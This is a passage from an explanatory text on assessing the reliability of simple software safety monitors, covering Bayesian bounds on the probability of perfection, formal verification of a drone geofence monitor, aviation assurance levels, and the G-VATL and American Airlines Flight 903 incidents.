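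The calculation also assumes that the outcome of one test does not affect the outcome of the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims, and derives conservative bounds for an assessor who doubts the assumption. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) calculates the lowest probability of future failure-free operation over a collection of inference problems instead of a single one.

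### Testing a monitor that may be fault-free

The assessor could also use failure-free tests to become more confident that the monitor itself is fault-free. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, studied how this confidence should change as the evidence accumulates. In the worst case it does not rise at all, even after an unlimited number of successful tests. After $n$ such tests, the probability that the monitor is fault-free is

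$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)(1-\theta)^n},$$

and for any given $n$, this stays close to $c$ if $\theta$ is small enough. The tests cannot distinguish a fault-free monitor from one that almost never fails.

Partly to solve this problem, Zhao and colleagues require only a quasi-perfect monitor, where $\varepsilon$ is again the largest fraction of demands on which it may fail. Testers then don't need to distinguish it from a fault-free one. Any worse monitor fails on more than $\varepsilon$ of demands, so it will probably fail at least once if they run many more than $1/\varepsilon$ tests.

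Their model needs a little more prior information. Of all the programs that the developers might have produced, let $c$ be the share that is fault-free, and $h$ the share that fails on more than some much larger fraction $y$ of demands. Nothing is known about the rest, so the worst case puts them all just above $\varepsilon$. After $n$ failure-free tests, the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect is at most

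$$\frac{D}{c + D}, \quad\text{where}\quad D = (1-\varepsilon)^n(1-c-h) + (1-y)^n h.$$

The assessor does not know $c$ and $h$ exactly, but gives a lower limit for each with 95 per cent confidence. A larger $h$ lowers the bound, because tests soon expose programs that fail so often. The assessor also claims, with 95 per cent confidence, that system A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The three doubts of 5 per cent add up to 15 per cent, which leaves 85 per cent confidence in the result for the pair.

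Zhao and colleagues based their example loosely on the Knight and Leveson experiment, in which six of the 27 programs never failed, so they set the lower limit for $c$ at 6/27, or 22 per cent. They then repeated the calculation with a lower limit of 90 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the bounds on the pair's probability of failure on demand are as follows.

| Failure-free tests | Fault-free model, $c$ = 22% | Quasi-perfect model, $c$ = 22% | Fault-free model, $c$ = 90% | Quasi-perfect model, $c$ = 90% |
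|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^5$ | $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^7$ | $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The quasi-perfect model has a clear advantage only after ten million tests, and its bound cannot fall much below $\varepsilon$ however long testing continues. For realistic numbers of tests, the prior belief again matters far more than the tests. Both models are conservative, so an assessor can calculate both bounds and use the lower one.

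A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors would find it any easier to make these limited statements than to specify complete distributions, because the legal consequences of a mistake would be the same. Zhao and colleagues accept that the task remains difficult, but answer that an assessor who is unable to make even these statements cannot make a trustworthy claim by their method and should refuse to make one.

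Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found a different problem with the assumption that a faulty B fails whenever A does. The assumption means that B either never fails or fails at least as often as A. Popov finds this belief hard to defend as plausible, although it is certainly pessimistic before any tests. If neither system fails in testing, the revised belief remains conservative. But if A fails and B works, the calculation gives the absurd result that B is certainly fault-free and the pair can never fail, because a faulty B would have failed too.

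This could easily happen in a drone trial. If the autopilot flies too close to the edge and the monitor raises its alarm, an assessor who still assumes that faulty monitors miss every violation has to conclude from that one success that the monitor is fault-free. The assessor could avoid this conclusion by recording only whether the pair as a whole failed, but that would also hide any trial in which the monitor failed and the autopilot did not, which would prove that the monitor is faulty. To learn from the alarm, the assessor has to estimate how often a faulty monitor would catch a violation, and the pessimistic assumption was meant to make that estimate unnecessary.

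## Why a simple monitor can be assured more readily

Failure-free tests provide little evidence that a monitor has no faults at all, so an assessor's confidence has to come mainly from examining the monitor's design and program. An assessor can establish far more by examining a small program than a large one, and a monitor's job allows its program to be small.

### Checking and doing

The drone's autopilot has to choose between a huge number of possible motor commands many times a second, and most of its code exists to find a good one. The monitor needs no idea of what a good command is. Suppose that the permitted block, seen from above, is a rectangle 2,000 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. If the drone is $x$ metres east of the western edge and $y$ metres north of the southern edge, it is at least 50 metres inside the block when

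$$50 \le x \le 1950 \quad\text{and}\quad 50 \le y \le 2950.$$

The monitor needs only four comparisons to check the drone's position, however the autopilot brought it there. These comparisons stay the same if developers replace the autopilot's route planner or change how the autopilot finds obstacles in camera images.

Littlewood and Rushby observe that software requirements typically describe tasks to perform, whereas a good monitor checks a property that must stay true, which engineers call an invariant. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a given piece of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check this, and a conventional guidance system can take over when the aircraft strays. They also suggest that designers can sometimes change the plan for a machine to make an easy check possible. For example,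 a driverless shuttle bus needs a way to recognise other traffic if it runs on an ordinary road, but not if it runs on its own isolated track.

Some checks are nearly as hard as the task being monitored. A monitor that must stop a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them first, which is a large part of the car's own task. A simple monitor's advantage is greatest when a few reliable measurements are enough to detect a violation. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that a monitor and its fallback make the system more complex and may introduce failures of their own.

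### Examining every case

Suppose the drone's monitor receives each position as two 16-bit numbers. It then has $2^{32}$ possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion, and a computer that tests a million every second can test them all in about 72 minutes. If the monitor also uses the previous position, perhaps to estimate the drone's speed, there are $2^{64}$ combinations, and the same computer would need about 585,000 years. The autopilot could not be tested this way. Even a small black-and-white camera, with 640 by 480 pixels and 256 shades of grey, could send it so many different pictures that their number has about 740,000 digits.

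A simple monitor is also easier to review by reading its code. If it makes four true-or-false comparisons, there are at most 16 combinations of results, and a reviewer can consider each one. A program with forty independent true-or-false decisions in a row has about a trillion possible paths, too many to consider individually.

As the example of the previous position shows, much depends on the monitor's memory, which also makes tests harder to trust. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that predicting future behaviour from tests assumes that nothing gradually builds up inside the system. For example, a 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after about 50 days, long after many tests have ended. A monitor that keeps nothing from one reading to the next cannot develop this kind of fault.

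A small program also contains less code that isn't required. Bloomfield and Rushby divide software verification into three tasks: showing that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that everything else in the program is harmless. The last task can be surprisingly large. A team that needs a few trigonometric functions may install a whole mathematical library and then have to show that the rest of it is harmless. The drone's monitor needs no library, and its developers have only one requirement to understand.

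### One failure refutes the claim

A single failure disproves the claim that a monitor is fault-free, but an assessor can still support a claim about a failure rate after a failure by testing for longer. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* gives the figures for an assessor who wants 99 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours. A test of 4,605 hours without a failure is enough, and so is a test of 6,638 hours with one failure.

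This makes the claim easier to attack, and therefore more convincing if the attacks fail. Testers looking for a single counterexample can go straight to the awkward cases, such as a drone exactly on the 50-metre line, in a corner of the block or at position zero. They don't have to reproduce the conditions of real use in the right proportions, as they would to measure a failure rate.

If a thorough search finds no faults in a monitor that makes four comparisons, that is good evidence that it has none. The same search of the autopilot would almost certainly find a fault, and a single fault would defeat the claim that it is fault-free. Littlewood and Rushby apply this strict rule only to the tests and proofs that developers offer to an assessor. Finding and repairing faults earlier in development may be acceptable.

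### From a sentence to a running check

The strongest evidence for a monitor comes from mathematics. In formal verification, as Rushby describes it in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), engineers write both the claim about a program and a description of the program in a formal language, and software tools produce or check a proof that the program satisfies the claim. The drone's requirement shows what this involves:

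*The monitor raises the alarm whenever the drone is less than 50 metres from the edge of its block.*

Let $d(t)$ be the distance from the drone to the nearest edge at time $t$, and let $a(t)$ mean that the alarm is on. An obvious translation is

$$\text{for all } t:\quad d(t) < 50 \;\Rightarrow\; a(t).$$

This formula is wrong. Distance is positive on both sides of the edge, so a drone 200 metres outside the block has $d = 200$, and the formula does not require an alarm. Rushby recommends challenging a formal statement by trying to prove things that should follow from it. An engineer who tried to prove that the alarm is on whenever the drone is outside the block would fail, because the drone at 200 metres is a counterexample. Replacing the distance with the four comparisons fixes the formula, because a drone outside the block always fails at least one of them.

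The formula also covers every instant, but the monitor receives only separate readings. At 20 metres per second and five readings a second, the drone moves 4 metres between readings, so it could be up to 4 metres past the 50-metre line before a reading shows it. The engineer can widen the margin to 54 metres and state the requirement only for the readings. Let $s_k$ mean that reading $k$ places the drone at least 54 metres inside the block.

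The alarm should also stay on once it has started. Otherwise the autopilot would regain control as soon as the fallback moved the drone back over the line. The alarm $a_k$ after reading $k$ should therefore be on if, and only if, at least one reading so far has been unsafe:

$$a_k \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{there is some } j \le k \text{ for which } s_j \text{ is false}.$$

A program that followed this definition literally would have to store every reading. But a single stored bit is enough:

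$$a_0 = \text{off}, \qquad a_k = a_{k-1} \;\text{ or }\; \text{not } s_k.$$

The proof that this works is short. Before the first reading, the alarm is correctly off, because no reading has been unsafe. If the alarm was correct after reading $k-1$, it is correct after reading $k$, because it is on exactly when an earlier reading or the new one was unsafe. It is therefore correct after every reading, however long the flight lasts, whereas testing could not cover all these sequences of readings.

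The finished program makes four comparisons when a reading arrives, combines the result with the stored bit and sets the alarm. A careless programmer can still introduce a fault. Many computers represent the outcome of an impossible calculation by a special value, "not a number", and treat any comparison with it using $<$, $>$, $\le$ or $\ge$ as false. If the receiver sends this value for $x$, the instruction "raise the alarm if $x < 54$ or $x > 1946$" does not raise the alarm, but "raise the alarm unless $x \ge 54$ and $x \le 1946$" does. The two instructions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, so a proof about ordinary numbers does not reveal this difference. Rushby similarly warns that square roots and the limited precision of computers may not behave as the mathematics assumes.

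### Writing a monitor or generating it

Engineers can write the monitor by hand and then prove that it satisfies the formula, or they can give the formula to a tool that generates the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby accept both methods. They take the second from runtime verification, where researchers have developed languages for writing requirements, such as EAGLE and RULER. A tool can turn a requirement written in one of these languages into an efficient and provably correct monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the requirement is violated.

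A handwritten monitor needs its own proof, and a new one after every change. A single proof about a generator can cover every monitor it produces, and an engineer who wants a wider margin changes only the formula. But the generator is usually a larger program than the monitor, and a fault in it could affect every product that uses it. Neither method protects against a wrong formula.

Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021), in *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)*, built a tool that generates monitors to check messages between two programs. In their example, a client must log in before it requests a protected resource from a server, and must give up its access afterwards so that others can use the resource. An engineer specifies the permitted order of messages in a formal expression called a session type. The tool turns this into a program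 that sits between the client and server and checks each message. The monitor does not need the source code of either program, and the programs can be written in any language.

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues proved that if one of their monitors flags a program, that program violates the session type. They also proved that no monitor of this kind with that property can catch every program that violates the type. For example, a client with a bad instruction in a branch that never runs violates the session type, which covers all its branches, but it sends exactly the same messages as a correct client. A monitor that sees only messages cannot tell the two apart. This limit should not matter for a safety monitor, because an instruction that never runs cannot harm anyone.

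Some requirements can never be seen to fail. For example, a monitor cannot detect a violation of "The drone eventually returns to its depot", because a drone that has not returned yet may still do so. Adding a deadline, such as 40 minutes after take-off, makes the requirement one that a monitor can check.

### What can still be wrong after a proof

Rushby expects most of the remaining faults in verified software to come from the formal statements that people write, and few from the proofs. He bases this on his experience carrying out many formal verifications. He leaves aside mistakes in the safety requirements, which seem to cause most failures of safety-critical systems, because such a mistake would call the whole system into question, not only its monitor.

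A formal statement that no tool has analysed is, in his view, no more likely to be right than a program that nobody has ever run. It may even be less likely, because most people have better intuitions about programs. Researchers used tools to check a number of specifications in a formal language called Z, including some from industry, and found flaws in most of them. One kind of flaw is a contradiction, such as assuming both that the receiver's error is always below 5 metres and that it sometimes reaches 10. A tool can derive any claim from a contradiction, including the claim that the monitor is fault-free. Engineers can rule out contradictions by showing that at least one possible situation satisfies all the assumptions. A statement that is consistent but wrong, like the formula with the unsigned distance, is harder to find.

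Rushby is also concerned about what the proof leaves out. Engineers often prove properties of an algorithm or a model, which someone must then turn into a program that runs on a real processor. A project may also use several analysis tools that interpret the same text differently. Researchers have verified whole stacks of software and hardware together, but Rushby wrote in 2009 that most applications still relied on informal evidence for the lower layers, such as long and widespread use. He therefore wants verified programs to be tested thoroughly on the actual machine, and suggests generating the tests automatically from the most detailed formal description.

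People outside the field tend to worry most about the proof tools. A theorem prover is often far more complex than the program it verifies, and Rushby says that all the major ones have had flaws. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Some provers can use any search method but accept a step only if a small central program, the kernel, approves it. The kernel of one such prover, HOL Light, has about 400 lines, and a stronger version of HOL Light has proved it sound. (By a theorem of Gödel's, a sound prover cannot prove its own soundness.) Other provers write out a record of the proof for a separate checker. In both designs a small program checks the work of a larger, possibly faulty one, as the monitor does on the drone. Rushby knew of no case in which anyone had relied elsewhere on a false theorem from a major verification system.

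His concerns are much the same as those Fetzer raised in his attack on formal verification more than twenty years earlier. Most people in the field ignored that attack because they already knew about these weaknesses. Rushby proposes estimating how likely each weakness is and reducing that likelihood until the risk is acceptable.

### Missed deadlines

In 2010 Burns and Littlewood applied the product result to computers that must finish their calculations on time. An aircraft's control computer may have to issue a new command every few hundredths of a second, and a correct command that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one. In their design, two computers calculate the critical commands, and a timing failure occurs only if both miss the same deadline. Computer A also does all the other jobs, such as data gathering, that safety does not require, while computer B does only the critical calculations.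 B repeats this work instead of checking A, so it is not a monitor, but the argument that it is free of faults also relies on its simplicity.

To show that B never misses a deadline, engineers need an upper limit on the time that each part of its program can take. They can run the program many times and record the longest time they see, but the true maximum may be longer. Or they can calculate a limit from a model of the program and the processor, which is called static analysis. If the model is right, then

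$$\text{longest observed time} \;\le\; \text{true maximum} \;<\; \text{calculated limit}.$$

On a modern processor the calculated limit can be much higher than anything observed. Burns and Littlewood use measurements for A, usually with a safety factor, and the calculated limit for B. They also make B easier to analyse by starting its tasks only at fixed times, switching between them in a simple way and using a minimal operating system. This wastes some of the processor's capacity, which B can spare because it has less to do. A simpler model of the processor also gives a higher limit, but engineers can be more confident in that limit.

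Burns and Littlewood name four ways in which the claim for B could be wrong. The model of the hardware may be inaccurate, the theory behind the analysis may have a flaw, the analysis tool may have a bug, or the engineers may use it incorrectly. The first two have happened. In a 1993 system, the processor's handbook gave the wrong delay for one instruction. In 1994, researchers published a supposedly proven analysis of delays on the CAN bus, a network that connects devices in cars, and engineers used it to verify systems in at least 20 million cars. In 2007, other researchers found a flaw in the analysis that could make its results too optimistic.

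A flaw in a widely used proof went unnoticed for 13 years. But Burns and Littlewood say neither mistake would have caused missed deadlines. Systems like B have time to spare, and when one task takes longer than expected, others usually take less than their maximum time. The share of flawed proofs would therefore overstate the probability of imperfection.

For a simple system with good tools and observed times well below the calculated limits, Burns and Littlewood judge B's probability of imperfection to be less than $10^{-3}$, and possibly less than $10^{-4}$. They think it would then be reasonable to claim that the pair has fewer than $10^{-7}$ timing failures per hour. For example, if A missed one deadline in 1,000 hours, a probability of $10^{-4}$ for B would give exactly this rate. They admit that such estimates are largely subjective. Their calculation also assumes that the deadlines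 are right.

### How small the probability of imperfection can be

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that an assessor could credibly put the probability of imperfection of a well-verified system between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$. For the drone, whose autopilot breaks the requirement once in 10,000 hours, a probability of $10^{-2}$ gives a bound of one missed violation in a million hours, and $10^{-4}$ gives one in a hundred million.

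The lower end comes from Rushby's 2009 paper. He considers a pair of systems in which the complex one fails on one demand in 10,000, and thinks that in a balanced design the simple one should have a similar probability of imperfection. He believes assessors could justify $10^{-4}$ for mistakes in the formal statements, a similar figure for gaps in the analysis, and $10^{-5}$ or less for an unsound proof tool. These add up to about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, twice his target. He also says he can suggest only the relative importance of these concerns, not how much each contributes, so the figures are best read as an illustration.

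Littlewood and Rushby wrote that nobody had any experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they had little idea what values would emerge in practice. They therefore used a cautious value of $10^{-2}$ in their example of two shutdown systems. They also wrote that some methods, such as sound static analysis, are known to eliminate certain kinds of fault completely, but that engineers usually know very little about how much a method improves software, even on average.

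To collect the missing data, an assessor would need to see about 300 monitors from the same development process, none of them faulty, to be 95 per cent confident that the process produces a faulty monitor less than once in 100 attempts. For a fault probability below $10^{-3}$ the number is about 3,000, and for $10^{-4}$ about 30,000. Someone would also have to establish that each monitor was fault-free.

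In the Knight and Leveson experiment, at least 21 of the 27 programs, or 78 per cent, contained a fault, which gives a rough idea of how often faults remain without formal verification. A monitor would have to be nearly 80 times less likely to contain a fault to bring that probability down to $10^{-2}$, and nearly 8,000 times less likely to bring it down to $10^{-4}$. The drone's monitor is far shorter than the students' programs, so a large improvement is plausible, but no experiment has shown an improvement of even a factor of 80.

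### Assurance levels in aircraft

Aviation has relied on a similar judgement for decades without putting a number on it. DO-178B, a guideline for aircraft software published in 1992, sets levels of assurance according to how much harm a failure could do. Each level has objectives that developers must meet. Rushby gives the number of objectives for each level and matches the levels with tolerable failure rates.

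| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Tolerable rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | $10^{-9}$ |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | about $10^{-7}$ |
| C | Major | 57 | $10^{-5}$ |

Level D, for less serious failures, has 28 objectives. Rushby finds it puzzling that eight more objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable, and that one more should do the same again.

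Level A differs from Level B mainly in its stricter rule about tests. Suppose the drone's monitor should raise the alarm if the drone is too close to the edge *or* the latest reading is too old. At Level B, the tests must produce both outcomes, alarm and no alarm. A drone near the edge and a drone far from it, both with fresh readings, would be enough. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the developers have to add a drone far from the edge with an old reading. The extra test would reveal a monitor that doesn't check the age of its readings, but it gives almost no evidence about how often the monitor would fail in service.

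Rushby resolves the puzzle with Littlewood's idea that such work supports a claim that the software is free of faults, rather than a claim about its failure rate. The extra test makes freedom from faults more likely, and fault-free software will meet any failure-rate target. He concedes that some people doubt whether more objectives mean better software, and that some objectives in certain standards have little evidence behind them.

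Littlewood and Rushby cite a group of experts from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe who were concerned about relying on development methods alone for the most critical functions, even at Level A. The experts suggested adding fault tolerance, for example through diverse systems or simple designs.

The 1996 guideline ARP 4754 allowed a Level C operational system with a Level A monitor. Rushby adds that any mechanism that coordinates the two must also meet Level A. On the drone, this would include the switch that takes control of the motors from the autopilot.

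If a Level C system fails at most $10^{-5}$ times per hour, then by the product result the pair reaches the catastrophic target of $10^{-9}$ only if the monitor's probability of imperfection is $10^{-4}$ or less, the most optimistic value in Littlewood and Rushby's range. With $10^{-2}$, the bound is a hundred times too high. The Level C figure is also uncertain, because it is the rate that regulators tolerate for major failures, not a measured one. Bloomfield and Rushby associate Level C with about $10^{-6}$, though they call their own figures speculative. At that rate, a probability of imperfection of $10^{-3}$ would be enough, provided that the two systems share no equipment that can fail.

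## Choosing the safety requirements to check

These figures concern how likely a monitor is to perform its check correctly. Its designers must also decide what it checks, and even a fault-free monitor may prevent nothing if it checks the wrong thing.

Littlewood and Rushby advise against basing a monitor's checks on the operational system's own specification, although it is already written in detail and engineers could turn each requirement into a check. They argue that critical software usually meets its specification, since guidelines such as DO-178B are good at ensuring that it does, so a monitor that checked the same requirements would rarely find a violation. The errors are often in the specification itself, and the monitor would repeat them. Other problems arise only when several components work together, even though each meets its specification.

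Littlewood and Rushby would take the requirements from the safety case of the whole system. The drone's safety case would contain the claim that the drone never enters the approach path, without specifying how the autopilot works. The autopilot's specification, by contrast, might require it to calculate a new route within two seconds of a change in the wind. An autopilot could always meet this deadline and still fly the drone out of its block if it calculated a bad route.

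A monitor of this kind is redundant if the safety case is sound, because the case must already show that the operational system satisfies the claims the monitor checks. Littlewood and Rushby accept this, but say that the monitor protects against flaws in the safety case. It does not protect against errors in the claims themselves.

### The fuel emergency on G-VATL

Littlewood and Rushby's main example is the Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in two of its tanks in February 2005. The official British account is Barnett's *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007).

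The aircraft took off from Hong Kong for London at 16:21 UTC on 7 February with 293 passengers and about 136 tonnes of fuel. Each of its four engines draws fuel from its own tank in the wing. Two computers refill these tanks from tanks in the centre, the outer wings and the tail. The computer with the better health rating is the master and commands the pumps and valves, while the other stands by. As long as the centre tank has fuel, the master should keep the tank for engine 1 between 17,200 and 18,200 kg.

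At 19:34 the transfers stopped. The master had probably lost its outputs, so its commands no longer reached the pumps and valves, and its messages no longer reached the warning system. The standby computer did not take over. Over the next seven and a half hours, the falling level in the tank for engine 1 should have caused five warnings.

| Time (UTC) | Fuel left for engine 1 | Warning that should have appeared |
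|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | No transfer from the centre tank |
| 21:14 | 14,000 kg | No transfer from the centre tank |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | No transfer from the tail tank |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | No transfer from the outer tanks |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel |

Only the master could send these warnings, and the pilots saw none of them. The aircraft also had a separate backup device that measured the fuel and sent its own signal when the tank fell to somewhere between 704 and 840 kg. At the rate engine 1 was burning fuel, this must have happened a few minutes after 03:00. But the computer that displays warnings ignored the signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and one of them still appeared to be working.

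The pilots looked at the fuel page six times after the transfers stopped, never for more than about 12 seconds. The page showed correct quantities in green, and the total on board was correct. Barnett remarks that people are poorly suited to routine monitoring, and these pilots had been in darkness for about 17 hours.

The crew first learned of the problem at about 03:28, when engine 1 lost power and the aircraft swung to one side. Minutes later engine 4 began to fail, but it recovered when the captain opened the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies. (Littlewood and Rushby write in their summary that both engines stopped.) More than 25 tonnes of fuel remained on board. The aircraft landed in Amsterdam on three engines at 04:10, and nobody was hurt.

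### Correct commands that never arrived

Each fuel computer already had an internal monitor. One processor calculated the commands, and another repeated the calculation and compared the results. This design treated a computer as working properly if its commands were right, even if a valve did not respond to them. On G-VATL, both computers correctly worked out which valves should open. When the valves stayed shut, the computers recorded valve faults.

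The health ratings, which ran from level 0 (healthiest) to level 7, had a similar weakness. A computer whose interface to the pumps and valves had failed was at level 4, but a false report about a temperature sensor could put the other computer at level 5. A computer that could not control anything could therefore remain the master. Barnett could not establish the actual ratings during the flight, but thinks the standby computer failed to take over because its rating was worse. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as a conceptual mistake about how to assess a fuel computer's health, which led to faults in the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer.

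The specification and a programming error both contributed to the incident. A third processor in each fuel computer was meant to shut the computer down if a low-fuel warning was due but had not gone out, but the error had removed this ability from that version of the software. Without the error, the master computer should have handed control to the standby about half an hour before engine 1 stopped. The G-VATL incident supports Littlewood and Rushby's argument, but it is also an example of software that did not do what its designers intended.

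### Checking where the fuel is

Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored the distribution of the fuel. A monitor for engine 1 might check this requirement:

*While the centre tank contains usable fuel, the tank for engine 1 contains at least 14,000 kg.*

The check needs only two measurements. A separate monitor would have raised the alarm at 21:14, more than six hours before the engine lost power, whereas the backup device sent its signal only 20 to 25 minutes before. Littlewood and Rushby expect few false alarms from such a check, which seems reasonable because the limit is 3,200 kg below the level at which refilling should start.

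However, the aircraft already had almost exactly this check. The warnings due at 19:41 and 21:14 were about fuel that had stayed in the centre tank when it should have moved, but only the failed computer could send them. A better requirement would not have helped if the same computer had to check it.

The late signal from the backup device would probably have been enough if the warning computer had not ignored it. Barnett concludes that the pilots would then have moved the fuel by hand. He recommended that this signal always trigger a warning, and Airbus changed the wiring and software accordingly. He also found that European rules required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and all helicopters, but not on large airliners. On this flight, the lack of an independent warning did more harm than the choice of what to check.

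### The blank displays on Flight 903

On 12 May 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 from Boston was descending towards Miami. The pilots believed that the automatic throttle was holding the speed at 210 knots, but it was no longer engaged when they levelled off at 16,000 feet. The aircraft slowed to less than 180 knots. As it turned right to enter a holding pattern, it banked past 50 degrees and stalled. It pitched and rolled for about 34 seconds before the pilots recovered at about 13,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously injured.

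The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to the pilots' failure to maintain speed and their poor stall recovery. Its finding, as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (1997), does not mention a monitor, although one had made the recovery harder.

During the upset, the pilots' main electronic displays disappeared for two or three seconds, leaving white diagonal lines across the screens. The pilots had only their standby instruments for speed, altitude and the aircraft's attitude. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

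The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains the cause. The computers that generate the displays also check whether the data they receive are reliable. If a quantity such as roll angle or airspeed changes faster than a set limit, the computer resets and tests itself for several seconds. The limit for roll was 40 degrees per second, and the flight recorder showed that the aircraft had really exceeded it. (Littlewood and Rushby describe the monitor as a check on the electronic connection that carries the data, but they give the same limit.)

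In a stall, a roll rate above the limit may well be real, and that is when pilots most need their displays. The limit probably looked safe to its designers because an airliner in normal flight does not roll nearly that fast, so such a reading would almost certainly mean that the data were wrong. Airbus told the NTSB that this was the first report of such a reset during an upset.

Another protective device on the same flight failed for a similar reason. The A300 has a limiter that reduces how far the rudder can move as speed increases, because a large movement at high speed can overload the tail. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), the limiter could keep up with speed changes of about 2.4 knots per second between 165 and 220 knots. This is enough for normal flight, but Flight 903 accelerated from 190 to 220 knots in three seconds. For about 20 seconds, the rudder could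 move further than its designers had intended. Five years later, investigators calculated that the loads on the tail fin had exceeded what the aircraft was certified for, and inspectors found damage to the fin.

The NTSB asked for new software that would not reset the displays during an upset. The Federal Aviation Administration later proposed a rule, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A300 B4–600, B4–600R, and F4–600R*, that would require airlines to replace the display computers to prevent temporary loss of data.

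Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor within the limits of that part of the aircraft. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, and suggest changes to the larger design, such as adding checksums to the data. A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from a message and the receiver calculates again. If the two results differ, the message changed on the way. This test works the same in level flight and in a stall, because it does not depend on how the aircraft is moving. It would not detect a wrong value sent by a sensor.

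### How well a requirement fits the danger

The monitor on Flight 903 correctly detected a fast roll, but a fast roll is a poor sign of bad data. Littlewood and Rushby use *fidelity* to mean how well a monitored requirement matches the event it stands for.

If the match is poor, a violation can occur without the event it was meant to reveal. This caused a harmful false alarm on Flight 903. Danger can also exist without a violation. On G-VATL, the fuel system had been failing for more than seven hours before the tank level fell far enough to trigger the backup signal.

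The drone's monitor has the same weakness. It is meant to keep the drone away from aircraft, but it checks only whether the drone is well inside its block. An aircraft that abandons a landing might turn and cross the block, where it could meet a drone that has not violated any requirement.

Let $r$ be the rate at which the drone would come dangerously close to an aircraft if it had no monitor. Let $u$ be the share of these encounters in which the drone does not violate the monitored requirement. The monitor cannot detect these encounters even if it is fault-free. It can miss the others only if it contains a fault, which has probability $p_B$. Leaving aside shared equipment, this gives

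$$\text{rate of undetected danger} \le r\,\big[u + (1-u)\,p_B\big].$$

Suppose that $r$ is $10^{-5}$ per hour, $p_B$ is $10^{-3}$, and the aircraft has strayed into the block in one encounter in 50. The bound is then

$$10^{-5} \times (0.02 + 0.98 \times 10^{-3}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

which is 21 times what it would be if the requirement covered every encounter. Proving that the monitor is certainly fault-free would lower the bound by only about 5 per cent. The operator would gain far more from a requirement that also took account of where the aircraft are, even if the monitor became more complicated and its probability of imperfection doubled.

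Littlewood and Rushby treat a poor fit as a matter of reliability and keep it out of $p_B$. In the drone example, an aircraft will cross the block sooner or later, so if the monitor were required to cover this case, it would certainly be imperfect. Its $p_B$ would then be 1, and it would get no credit under the product result, although it can detect 49 out of 50 dangerous encounters.

The separation has a drawback, because the evidence for a small $p_B$ does not help engineers estimate $u$. They cannot learn how often aircraft abandon a landing from a proof about the drone's program. They have to estimate this from air traffic records, and the frequency of rare events is hard to measure.

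An average can also hide where the errors fall. Suppose bad data cause ten readings above the roll limit for every one that a real upset causes. Inferring bad data from a fast roll is then right ten times out of eleven, but every mistake happens on an aircraft that is already in trouble. Tests in normal flight would not reveal the problem, because an aircraft in normal flight never reaches the limit.

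Designers can adjust the limits and change what happens after an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby want them to make these choices within the safety case, weighing together how well the requirement indicates the danger, the monitor's probability of imperfection and the consequences of a false alarm. They see little point in demanding a very small probability of imperfection for a monitor whose requirement is a poor indicator of the danger.

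### Requirements that a monitor can check

Some requirements from a safety case cannot be checked while a system runs, because a monitor has only a finite record of the readings so far. A requirement is checkable if every infinite sequence of readings that violates it begins with a finite sequence that already proves the violation, whatever readings follow.

"Never leave this airspace" passes this test. One accurate reading outside the airspace proves a violation, and nothing the drone does later can undo it. Computer scientists call such a requirement a *safety property*, even if it has nothing to do with danger.

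"Eventually deliver the parcel" fails the test for the same reason as the earlier requirement that the drone eventually return to its depot. Both are *liveness properties*, which require something good to happen but set no deadline.

A deadline, such as delivery within 40 minutes, makes the requirement checkable, but the requirement may fit its original purpose less well. A parcel that arrives after 41 minutes violates it, even though the delay may not matter to anyone, while a drone that breaks down after five minutes triggers no alarm for another 35. If the concern is that a drone could run out of power over the city, a better requirement is that its battery always has enough charge to reach the nearest landing site. A monitor can check this throughout the flight and raise an alarm while the drone can still land, much as a check on fuel distribution would have given the pilots of G-VATL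 more time.

A safety requirement must therefore be one that the monitor can check and whose violation it can detect before an accident. "Never hit an aircraft" is also a safety property, but a monitor that checked it directly would raise its alarm after the collision. The drone's monitor instead checks a stricter requirement, the 50-metre margin, which the drone violates before it reaches the approach path.

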